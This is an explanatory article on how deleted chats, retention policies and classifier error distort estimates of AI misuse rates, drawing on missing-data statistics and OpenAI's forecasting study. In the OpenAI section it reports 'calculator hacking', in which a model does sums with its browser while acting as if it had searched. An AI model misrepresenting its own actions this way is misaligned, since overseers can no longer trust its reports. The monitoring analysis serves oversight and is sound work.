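# Estimating how common AI misuse is when misusers delete their records

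## How misuse is counted and how records disappear

An AI misuse rate is the share of an AI system's use that breaks the provider's rules or aims at harm. Companies estimate it from the conversations they have stored, and outside researchers estimate it from collections of chats they obtain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all store conversations from their chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some estimates cover all kinds of misuse, while others cover only jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. The rate of attempted jailbreaks can be many times the rate of successful ones.

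Stored records leave out some conversations because users delete chats or choose modes that keep them only briefly, and companies discard some records themselves. The prevalence is the share of all conversations in a period, kept or not, that involve misuse. The retained misuse rate is the same share among the conversations still available for analysis. If people who misuse a system delete their chats more often than other people do, the retained misuse rate will be lower than the prevalence, and taking a larger sample of the same records won't reduce the gap.

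### From stored chats to a percentage

To calculate a misuse rate, an analyst picks a unit (a message, a conversation or an account) and draws a sample of stored records. A human reviewer or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) then labels each record as misuse or not. The rate is the share of the sample labelled as misuse.

The misuse rate can vary widely with the unit of measurement. A small service might have 200 accounts, which produce 1,000 conversations and 10,000 messages in a month. If four of those accounts send 30 harmful messages across 10 conversations, the misuse rate would correctly be 2% of accounts, 1% of conversations or 0.3% of messages. The account rate is not always the highest. If the only misuse came from one account that opened 50 conversations to try 50 jailbreaks, the account rate would be 0.5% and the conversation rate 5%.

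The sampling method also affects estimates of misuse. For Signals, its dataset on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI samples uniformly over messages. For an earlier paper, its researchers sampled conversations and then picked one message from each. A 100-message chat and a 2-message chat counted equally under the older method, but under the newer one the longer chat supplies, on average, 50 times as many sampled messages. OpenAI notes that the switch changed some of the reported shares. A user who argues with a model for an hour to get past a refusal would count for far more under the newer method.

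Labelling conversations adds further errors. A classifier has a detection rate, the share of misuse that it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of benign conversations that it wrongly flags. Suppose these are 90% and 1%. In the service with 10 misuse conversations out of 1,000, the classifier would flag 9 of the 10 and about 10 of the 990 benign ones, so the measured misuse rate would be 1.9% when the true rate is 1%. Human reviewers could remove the false alarms, but privacy rules often prevent them from reading the conversations. For the ChatGPT usage paper, according to the HBS AI Institute, language-model classifiers labelled about 1.1 million de-identified conversations, and nobody on the research team saw what users had written.

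### One conversation, from typing to erasure

Suppose someone with a personal ChatGPT account asks for help with a phishing email, gets an answer, and deletes the chat that evening.

During a conversation, any real-time classifier the provider runs can score the text without a person reading it. Outside companies may also receive fragments. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared some information with third parties during a normal chat. Usually this was the conversation's address or identifier, but three chatbots shared readable text. The fragments go to advertising and analytics firms, which have no part in counting misuse.

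Until the user deletes it, the chat sits in the account and on OpenAI's servers. A limited number of staff and contractors can open it for purposes OpenAI lists, which are investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user who has asked for support, handling legal matters, and improving the models unless the user has opted out. So a safety team with a reason to look can read the phishing request in full and see which account sent it. A research team generally sees less detail. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes two versions of Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising usage in bulk. Research runs produce only aggregate patterns and give employees no access to raw conversations. With safety runs, a small number of authorised staff can link the results back to individual accounts.

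An outside auditor is in a worse position than either team, and usually has only the figures or datasets that the company releases. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared how five chatbots handle user data. He relied on policies, help pages and screen notices, and did not claim to audit what happens inside the companies' systems.

When a user deletes a chat, it leaves the screen at once but stays on OpenAI's servers for a while. Under *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, OpenAI schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons, such as a court order like the one in the *New York Times* litigation. Abuse investigators may still be able to access the text during those weeks, but a Signals sample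 drawn the next day would lack it, because OpenAI removes the content of deleted conversations from that dataset.

"Deleted" can therefore mean removed from the user's screen, the research sample or the company's servers, and these removals may happen months apart. Google says complete removal from its servers usually takes around two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month, and its encrypted backups can hold data for up to six months.

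ChatGPT can keep a memory, a short profile of the user that it draws on in later chats. Citing OpenAI's help pages, Rojas (2026) pointed out in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. The surviving memory matters for privacy but is of little use for counting misuse, since a remembered detail is not a conversation that anyone could label.

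### Other ways out of the records

A temporary chat never enters the user's history unless the user saves it. Seven of the 20 chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested offered temporary chats. The user chooses this mode before typing anything, so a person who plans to misuse the system can arrange in advance for the record to be short-lived.

When users opt out of model training, their chats stay in their accounts and on the servers, and abuse investigators can still open them, but OpenAI excludes those users from the Signals sample. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that all six of the large US developers it examined appeared to train on chats by default, and that some offered no opt-out. Christakis reports that at least two providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click override a user's opt-out for a whole conversation.

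For businesses, the largest source of missing records is zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. A single contract can keep everything the customer's own users type out of the provider's records. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so part of the job of noticing misuse moves to a company that may not want to publish a rate. Some data is still stored under these arrangements. OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because the law requires it to report such material. When a customer of Google's cloud service has Gemini look things up in Google Search, Google keeps search queries derived from the prompts in its logs for up to three days, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

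Closing an account removes all its chats. At OpenAI, a person can open a new account with the same email address 30 days after full deletion, and anyone who does so would appear as two people in a count by account.

Companies also remove records themselves, which may be the most difficult case for estimating a misuse rate. OpenAI drops content from banned and deactivated accounts before it draws the Signals sample, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* describes another usage study that excluded banned users. This is sensible in a study of ordinary use, but in a misuse study it would remove many of the cases the company had already found, since misuse is a common ground for a ban. Misuse conversations would then be more likely than benign ones to be missing, a problem called selective deletion, even if no user had hidden anything.

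In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as legal obligations and legal claims. King and colleagues list the right to delete personal information among six rights that the California Consumer Privacy Act gives California residents.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

Retention periods vary by company and product, and companies revise them often. The current terms for personal accounts are in OpenAI's page on ChatGPT, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Businesses and software developers mostly reach the models through an API, which lets other programs connect to them, and different terms apply there. Those terms are in OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and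 Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud customers have separate terms, set out in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Product and date of rules | Ordinary retention | Shorter or no storage | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal (OpenAI, November 2026) | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days | De-identified chats; chats needed for security or legal reasons |
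| OpenAI API (OpenAI, November 2026) | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include classifier outputs: up to 30 days | Zero data retention or "modified abuse monitoring", with OpenAI's approval: customer content stays out of those logs | Logs needed by law or to prevent harm; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Claude, personal (Anthropic, July 2026) | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days | Incognito chats: never used for training | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; safety scores: up to 7 years |
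| Anthropic API (Anthropic, June 2026) | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention by agreement | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; safety scores: up to 7 years |
| Gemini apps, personal (Google, October 2026) | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years |
| Gemini API (Google, February 2026) | 55 days | None listed | None listed |
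| Google Cloud (Google Cloud, November 2026) | Prompts that classifiers find suspicious: up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement: exempt by default | None listed |

If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic can keep de-identified chats for up to five years, but Christakis notes that deleting a chat overrides this longer period. Google keeps any chat that a human reviewer has read, detached from the account, even if the user deletes it. Business terms for the most capable models are changing, with Anthropic requiring 30 days' retention and OpenAI testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

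Retention rules for flagged chats can bias estimates of misuse. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A deleted chat that was not flagged is normally removed from the servers within 30 days. An analyst who sampled all the remaining chats a year later could therefore overestimate misuse, because flagged chats are kept longer than other deleted ones. Sampling only the chats that users chose to keep could lead to an underestimate. Neither sample would include deleted misuse that the classifier had missed.

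### Three kinds of missing data

Whether an analyst can correct a misuse rate for missing records depends more on why they are missing than on how many there are. Statisticians therefore classify missing data by cause.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a record is missing does not depend on anything about the record. An example is a storage fault that wipes one chat in twenty, regardless of who wrote it or what it contains. The surviving chats are a smaller but representative sample, so the misuse rate among them differs from the true rate only by chance.

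Data are missing at random when the chance that a record is missing depends only on things the analyst can still observe. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations, 800 on a free plan with 16 cases of misuse (2%) and 200 on a paid plan with one case (0.5%), so the overall prevalence is 1.7%. Free users delete half of their misuse conversations and half of their benign ones, and paid users delete none. That leaves 9 misuse conversations among 600, or 1.5%. An analyst who knows how many conversations each plan originally had can recover the true prevalence by weighting each plan's retained rate by its original share of conversations (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%).

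Data are missing not at random when the chance that a record is missing depends on its unseen content, even after accounting for everything observed. If free users again delete 400 chats, but these now include 12 of the 16 misuse conversations, the 400 free chats that remain contain 4 cases, or 1%. The same weighting then gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.9%, little more than half the true rate, and the analyst would see nothing wrong in the 600 surviving records.

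A user who deletes a chat to hide misuse produces this last kind almost by definition, because the content that motivates the deletion is what the analyst can no longer see. Two people with the same plan, country and account age may each have a ten-message chat on the same evening, but if one of them asked for a phishing email, that person has a reason to delete the chat that the other lacks. Observable details such as plan or account age help only to the extent that they indicate what the chat contained. A safety score kept after the text is deleted would be a better indicator, but it would not help with misuse that the classifier failed to recognise.

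Analysts also cannot treat deleted chats as misuse. People delete chats about an illness, a divorce or a job search too, and once the text is gone, an analyst cannot tell those chats from a phishing request.

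## How far selective deletion can distort a misuse rate

Two deletion rates determine the size of the error. The misuse deletion rate, d1, is the chance that a misuse conversation is missing from the analyst's records, whether the user deleted it, a temporary chat expired or the company dropped it. The benign deletion rate, d0, is the same chance for a benign conversation.

Suppose a chatbot service has 100,000 conversations in a month and 1,000 of them are misuse, so the prevalence, p, is 1%. Users delete 60% of the misuse conversations (d1) and 10% of the benign ones (d0). That leaves 400 misuse conversations and 89,100 benign ones, so the retained misuse rate, q, is 400/89,500, or 0.447%, less than half the true rate. The deletion share, δ, is 10.5%, because users deleted 10,500 of the 100,000 conversations.

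The general formula is

q = p(1 − d1) / [p(1 − d1) + (1 − p)(1 − d0)]

The top line is the share of all conversations that are misuse and still on record. The bottom line is the share of all conversations still on record, which equals 1 − δ. Solving for the prevalence gives

p = q(1 − δ) / (1 − d1)

For the example service, this gives 0.447% × 0.895 / 0.4 = 1%. An analyst can measure q by labelling the surviving records, and a company that counts its conversations as they happen knows δ, but d1 remains unknown.

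The amount of deletion matters much less than the difference between the deletion rates for misuse and benign conversations. If users deleted 60% of both, the retained rate would still be 1%. When misuse is rare, q is roughly p multiplied by (1 − d1)/(1 − d0), a factor of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, in this example. A low overall deletion share therefore doesn't show that q is close to p. If every misuse conversation were deleted from the example service, q would fall to zero, while δ would rise only from 10.5% to 10.9%.

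### When deletion habits change

Suppose the misuse deletion rate at the example service rises from 40% to 70% over a year, perhaps because the company has made temporary chats easier to find. Misuse stays at 1% and benign users behave as before, but the retained rate falls from 0.67% to 0.34%. A company that had introduced a new safeguard that year could easily credit it with halving misuse. The company would get little warning from the deletion share, which would rise only from 10.3% to 10.6%.

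Deletion can hide a real increase in misuse in the same way. If misuse doubled to 2% while d1 rose from 40% to 70%, the retained rate would rise only from 0.67% to 0.68%.

Trends in the retained rate are more reliable when both deletion rates stay constant. With d1 at 60% and d0 at 10% throughout, a doubling of misuse from 1% to 2% would raise the retained rate from 0.447% to 0.899%, which understates misuse by more than half but still shows it roughly doubling. Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, examined a similar assumption about COVID-19, that confirmed cases undercounted infections by a constant multiple and so still tracked the epidemic's course. He found that the errors can cancel when the selection of people for testing, the share tested, the accuracy of the tests and the prevalence all stay constant, but that otherwise the estimated trend can be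 badly wrong. AI companies often revise their retention terms and privacy controls, so assuming constant deletion rates would require some evidence.

### What a billion records are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how little a larger sample helps against this kind of bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any average taken from incomplete records is the product of three numbers:

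error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population on record, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between an item's outcome and whether it is on record. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the records came to be incomplete, but it assumes the recorded values are correct.

For the example service, the outcome is 1 for misuse and 0 for anything else. The recorded share f is 0.895, which makes the middle term 0.343, and the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. The error is 0.447% minus 1%, or −0.553 percentage points, so the correlation is about −0.16. Meng also gives a formula for yes/no outcomes that produces the same answer by multiplying the difference between the two retention rates (0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5) by √(p(1 − p)/(f(1 − f))).

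A correlation of −0.16 is stronger than it sounds, because misuse is rare and this limits how negative the correlation can be. With this prevalence and this recorded share, the most negative possible value is −0.29, which would mean that every misuse conversation had been deleted.

Meng converts the correlation into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. The formula is f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², which gives about 324 for the example service. Survey statisticians have an older measure with the same name, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it reflects only the extra noise from uneven weights and ignores selection bias.

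A random sample of 324 conversations, drawn from everything people typed before anyone deleted anything, would contain about three cases of misuse, and an estimate based on it would typically be off by 0.55 percentage points. An estimate from the surviving logs is no more accurate, however many there are. Suppose the service had a billion conversations and the company labelled all 895 million survivors without a mistake. The estimate would still be 0.447%, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4465% to 0.4474%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." An analyst with 324 random conversations would report a much wider interval, which would better reflect the likely error.

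His own example was the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The correlation at the example service is about 30 times larger, but the service keeps 89.5% of its records, while the polls reached only 1% of voters. These two differences roughly offset each other.

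*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccine uptake with a known answer, the count of first doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Delphi-Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, but its effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10, and by May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. An Axios-Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses, recruited much more carefully, stayed within about 4 points of the CDC count.

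*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objected that Meng's framework does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The objection is fair as a point about what the framework measures, and a biased record can still be useful for other purposes. A safety team could, for example, learn of a new kind of phishing request from chats that nobody deleted. On trends, though, Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level.

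They could calculate all this because the CDC had counted the doses, but there is no equivalent count of AI misuse. Meng says explicitly that the correlation cannot be estimated from the sample itself, since the sample contains only what is on record. His identity shows how much a given degree of selective deletion distorts the misuse rate, but an analyst has to learn that degree from another source.

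### Two services with identical records

To see whether any analysis of the surviving chats could reveal the misuse deletion rate, we can compare the example service with a second one that also has 100,000 conversations, but where misuse is twice as common and misusers delete more.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse conversations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Benign conversations | 99,000 | 98,000 |
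| Misuse deletion rate (d1) | 60% | 80% |
| Benign deletion rate (d0) | 10% | 9.1% |
| Misuse conversations kept | 400 | 400 |
| Benign conversations kept | 89,100 | 89,100 |
| Conversations deleted | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Retained misuse rate (q) | 0.447% | 0.447% |

The 89,500 surviving chats could be identical at the two services, so an analyst given all of one service's remaining records and its number of deleted chats could not tell which service they came from. More months of data or a better classifier would not help, because the services differ only in what the 10,500 deleted chats contained.

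Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the prevalence (in statistical terms, it is not identified). With three unknowns (p, d1 and d0) and only two measured quantities (q and δ), many combinations of the unknowns fit the data equally well. Without further assumptions, the records place the prevalence only within a very wide range.

Mohan (2018), in *On Handling Self-masking and Other Hard Missing Data Problems*, gives a more extreme example. A yes/no variable is missing for half the population, and the records show "no" for 30% of the population and "yes" for 20%. These data fit a true "yes" share of 40% if values went missing purely by chance, 70% if only "yes" answers went missing, and 20% if only "no" answers did.

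*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states that when data are missing not at random, the quantities of interest cannot be identified without assumptions. An analyst may find it convenient to assume instead that records are missing at random once plan, country and so on are known, but *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) notes that this assumption is not generally verifiable from the observed data. The paper studies a weaker condition under which many standard methods still work. However, the two conditions are equivalent when the only possibilities are a complete record and a record with one particular part missing, so the weaker condition doesn't help when the misuse label is the only part that can be missing.

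### Why reweighting does not repair the rate

Weighting each group by its original share of conversations, as in the earlier example of free and paid plans, fails to correct the estimated misuse rate when deletion depends on content, even if the groups' misuse rates differ greatly.

Suppose the example service has 50,000 conversations in each of two countries, with 800 cases of misuse in one and 200 in the other. In both countries, users delete 60% of misuse conversations and 10% of the rest. The misuse rates among retained conversations are then 0.717% and 0.178%. Weighting the countries equally, to match their shares of all conversations, gives an estimate of 0.448%, compared with 0.447% unweighted and a true rate of 1%. Weighting by country corrects almost none of the error, even though country is a very good predictor of misuse, with a fourfold difference between the two.

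Country weights are too small for misuse chats. Only 40% of misuse chats survive, so each surviving one should count for 2.5 chats, while each surviving benign one should count for 1.11. But every chat from a given country must get the same weight, which is about 1.12 in one country and 1.11 in the other. Weighting by plan or account age has the same limitation. It can remove the error that arises because, say, new accounts both misuse the system more and delete more of everything, but not the error that arises because people within each group delete misuse more often than benign chats.

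Finer groups help only if they come close to separating misuse from benign use. Weights can also add noise, and Meng shows that uneven weights make an estimate worse unless they reduce the correlation between the outcome and being recorded. The ideal weight is one divided by the chance that a record survives, but analysts rarely know that chance for data that weren't collected by design.

The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, the other large survey that Bradley and colleagues examined, weighted its responses by education, age, sex, state and race, but still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than 10 percentage points in late May 2021. The researchers suspected that political partisanship and rural residence, which the survey had not weighted for, affected both vaccination and willingness to answer.

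### Drawing the causes of deletion

Some kinds of selective deletion are easier to correct for than others. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) sort them using diagrams in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each variable with missing values gets an extra point that represents whether its value is missing.

In one example, a school studies age, gender and obesity, but some pupils' weights are missing. If pupils lost their questionnaires by accident, the diagram has no arrow into the point representing missingness. If teenagers rebelliously refused to answer, an arrow runs to that point from age, which the school knows for every pupil. If obese pupils were too embarrassed to answer, the arrow comes from obesity itself.

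A quantity is recoverable if some method would get arbitrarily close to its true value as the amount of data grew. The obesity rate is recoverable when data are lost by accident, and also when age causes the losses, provided the estimate is weighted by age. A quantity can be recoverable even when data are missing not at random. Mohan and Pearl describe a case with two variables, each of which affects whether the other is missing, and show how to reconstruct both.

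The hard case is "self-masking", where a variable causes its own missingness. Mohan and Pearl prove that if a causal diagram has an arrow from a variable to its own missingness indicator, no method can recover the variable's distribution from the diagram alone, however large the sample. Self-masking is common in surveys on sensitive subjects. *Design-Based Causal Inference with Missing Outcomes* (2023) gives the example of people who refuse to answer questions about drug use. A person who deletes a chat because it contains a request for malware is another example.

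Misuse sometimes leads to deletion through an intermediate step, which *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) calls mediated self-masking. For example, a phishing request might trigger an on-screen warning that prompts the user to delete the chat. If the company kept a record of every warning, including those in deleted chats, and if misuse affected deletion in no other way, then the deleted chats with warnings would resemble the surviving chats with warnings. The analyst could then recover the prevalence of misuse by ordinary weighting. The second condition is hard to believe, because someone planning a phishing campaign could decide to delete the evidence without seeing a warning.

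The data can't show whether misuse itself makes a record more likely to be deleted. According to Mohan and Pearl, the missing-at-random assumption has testable consequences only when at least two variables have missing values, and here only the misuse label does.

There is a way to recover even a self-masking variable, if another variable related to it is available for everyone. In Mohan and Pearl's example, people hide their income because of its level, but their work experience is fully on record. For a chatbot, the equivalent could be an automatic flag that the company stores for every conversation and keeps after the text is gone. Suppose that among the surviving chats the flag appears on 80% of misuse and 2% of benign use, and that it appears on 2.78% of all conversations, deleted ones included. The prevalence then has to satisfy

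2.78% = 80% × p + 2% × (1 − p)

which gives p = 1%. The analyst never needs to know the misuse deletion rate. For yes/no variables, Mohan's exact condition for this to work comes down to two things. The data must reveal how often the flag appears on misuse and on benign chats, and those two rates must differ.

Using the flag to estimate misuse among deleted chats requires assuming that it behaves the same way on deleted and surviving chats of the same kind. Errors in this assumption matter most for benign chats, because there are so many of them. People also delete innocent conversations about drugs, illness or sex, and a classifier may wrongly flag those more often than most. If the flag appeared on 6% of the deleted benign chats and 2% of the surviving ones, the flagged share would rise to 3.18% of all conversations, and the same calculation would give a prevalence of 1.5%. Checking the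 assumption would require labels for the deleted chats. Survey researchers can sometimes follow up with a random sample of nonrespondents, but a company cannot label text it has erased.

### Adding an imperfect classifier

So far we have assumed that every surviving chat is labelled correctly. In practice, a classifier does most of the labelling, and its mistakes combine with the effects of deletion.

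Suppose the example service uses a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. It would flag 360 of the 400 surviving misuse conversations and about 445 of the 89,100 benign ones. That is 0.90% of the surviving records, close to the true prevalence of 1%. The two rates are close only by coincidence, because deletion removed more than half of the misuse conversations and false alarms, which make up 55% of everything flagged, roughly offset that loss.

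Improving the classifier would make the estimate worse. If engineers halved the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, the measured rate would drop to 0.65%, and the company's reports would show misuse falling by more than a quarter even though only the software had changed. Dempsey found the same kind of interaction in coronavirus testing, where selection bias and test error together could increase the overall error, reduce it or reverse its direction.

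The standard correction for classifier mistakes is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and now common in work that uses AI models as judges. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it starts from the fact that the flagged share is a mixture of correct detections and false alarms, and solves for the true share:

corrected rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

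For the example service this is (0.90% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.447%. The correction recovers the retained misuse rate exactly, but that rate is further from the true 1% than the uncorrected 0.90% was. To get to 1%, the analyst would also have to apply the deletion formula, which again requires d1.

When misuse is rare, the Rogan–Gladen correction is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. A company might estimate that rate by having people check 1,000 benign chats. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it should expect five false alarms, but three or seven would be unsurprising. Three would lead to a corrected misuse rate of 0.67%, and seven to 0.22%. Even an analyst who knew that d1 was 60% would then estimate the prevalence at 1.5% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

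With nine false alarms in the check, the corrected rate would be zero, and with ten it would be negative. Researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but this can bias estimates upward. In simulations of infection surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that estimates were too high on average when prevalence was 5% or less and the false-alarm rate was 5% or more, mostly because negative estimates were replaced with zero.

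Weak classifiers cause a different problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that when the detection rate is not much higher than the false-alarm rate, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the result becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an AI judge that monitored transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. A company can't conclude that misuse is rare just because its misuse classifier almost never flags anything.

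Selective deletion can also undermine the correction for classifier error, which assumes that the detection rate from the validation test applies to the records being measured. Users may be quickest to delete the most blatant misuse, which is also the easiest to detect. If the classifier catches 90% of misuse in its test set but only 70% of the subtler cases that survive at the example service, the flagged share falls to 0.81% and the corrected rate to 0.35%. Applying the deletion formula with the right value of d1 would give a prevalence of 0.78%, more than a fifth below the true value.

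## What published misuse statistics include and leave out

Studies that publish misuse rates don't report what share of misuse conversations were deleted, so readers can't use the deletion formula to estimate prevalence from those rates. They can still check which conversations each study left out and judge whether misuse was likely to be more common in those than in the ones it kept.

### OpenAI's forecasts of bad replies

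The most detailed rates for a live chatbot come from a July 2026 OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as a forecast for the newer model. The researchers then graded the newer model's real traffic in the same way. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without looking at those results, although they revised the forecasts after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

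The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and any conversation with a file attached. Some of these exclusions probably lower the measured misuse rate. A person planning a fraud has a reason to opt out of data sharing or use a Temporary Chat, and someone sending phishing emails in bulk would probably use the API. Leaving out Enterprise customers may raise the measured rate, since people are less likely to misuse an account their employer can inspect.

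Users may also have deleted some chats before OpenAI drew the sample. The GPT-5.4 conversations date from 12 to 26 March 2026, and OpenAI extracted them after that period ended. Someone who chatted on the first day therefore had at least two weeks to delete the record.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts and the rates measured after release were as follows, per 100,000 replies.

| Type of disallowed reply | Forecast | Measured |
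|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help involving self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The measured rates cover at most 0.27% of replies, the total if no reply fell into two categories. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 false cases per 100,000, nearly the whole measured rate for non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

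The forecasts were most useful for predicting large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2.

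### From bad replies to misuse

Calculator hacking cases give no information about users, but cases in other categories do. The study counts a case in the wrongdoing categories only when the model complies with a user's request about illegal or harmful conduct, so it leaves out requests the model refused. If the model at the example service complied in 5% of the 1,000 misuse conversations, a study of this kind would find 50 cases per 100,000 conversations, a twentieth of the true prevalence, even if nobody had deleted anything.

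The rate of bad replies can also change when users behave exactly as before. Hateful replies fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then rose to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. The simulations, which gave the older and newer models the same kind of earlier conversations to continue, predicted both the fall and the rise, which suggests that the models' behaviour accounted for much of the change. An analyst who used these figures to estimate the number of hateful users would have concluded that it roughly halved and then doubled within a few months.

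The method is the main part that carries over to misuse. A company could have a grader label the user's messages in the same sample to estimate how often people make harmful requests, whether or not the model complies. That estimate would have the same gaps because it would cover the same filtered conversations.

Checking the forecasts against later traffic would not reveal those gaps, because OpenAI filtered both sets of conversations in the same way. If deletion habits at the example service stayed the same, one month's retained misuse rate of 0.447% would perfectly forecast the next month's, and both would be less than half the true rate. A change in deletion habits could also go unnoticed, because forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic were already off by a factor of 1.75 on average. To cause an error that large, the misuse deletion rate at the example service would have to rise from 60%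 to about 77%. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the reasons the conversations they sample might differ from those after a release.

A better check would use records with different gaps. The researchers came close when they repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of chats whose users had agreed to their release. For each of three models, they regenerated the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's logs, but the study used OpenAI's own filtered traffic as the correct answer. A WildChat forecast higher than the misuse rate in that traffic would have counted as an error, even if the traffic was missing the misuse.

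### Sensitive chats, ordinary use and bans

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages.

Most of these conversations aren't misuse, but like misuse, they are hard to measure because they are rare and people have private reasons to delete them. If OpenAI drew its estimates from stored chats, the estimates are probably too low. A count of bad replies can also be much lower than a count of difficult conversations. A rate of 0.05% is 50 messages per 100,000, while the later study found 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000. The comparison is rough because the models, dates and graders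 differ, but the gap is more than tenfold.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2025 usage paper, describes ordinary use and gives no misuse rate. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, the study left out messages from logged-out users, deleted or banned accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of training. Someone hiding misuse might well stay logged out, opt out or delete their account afterwards, so a misuse rate calculated from the remaining messages would almost certainly be too low.

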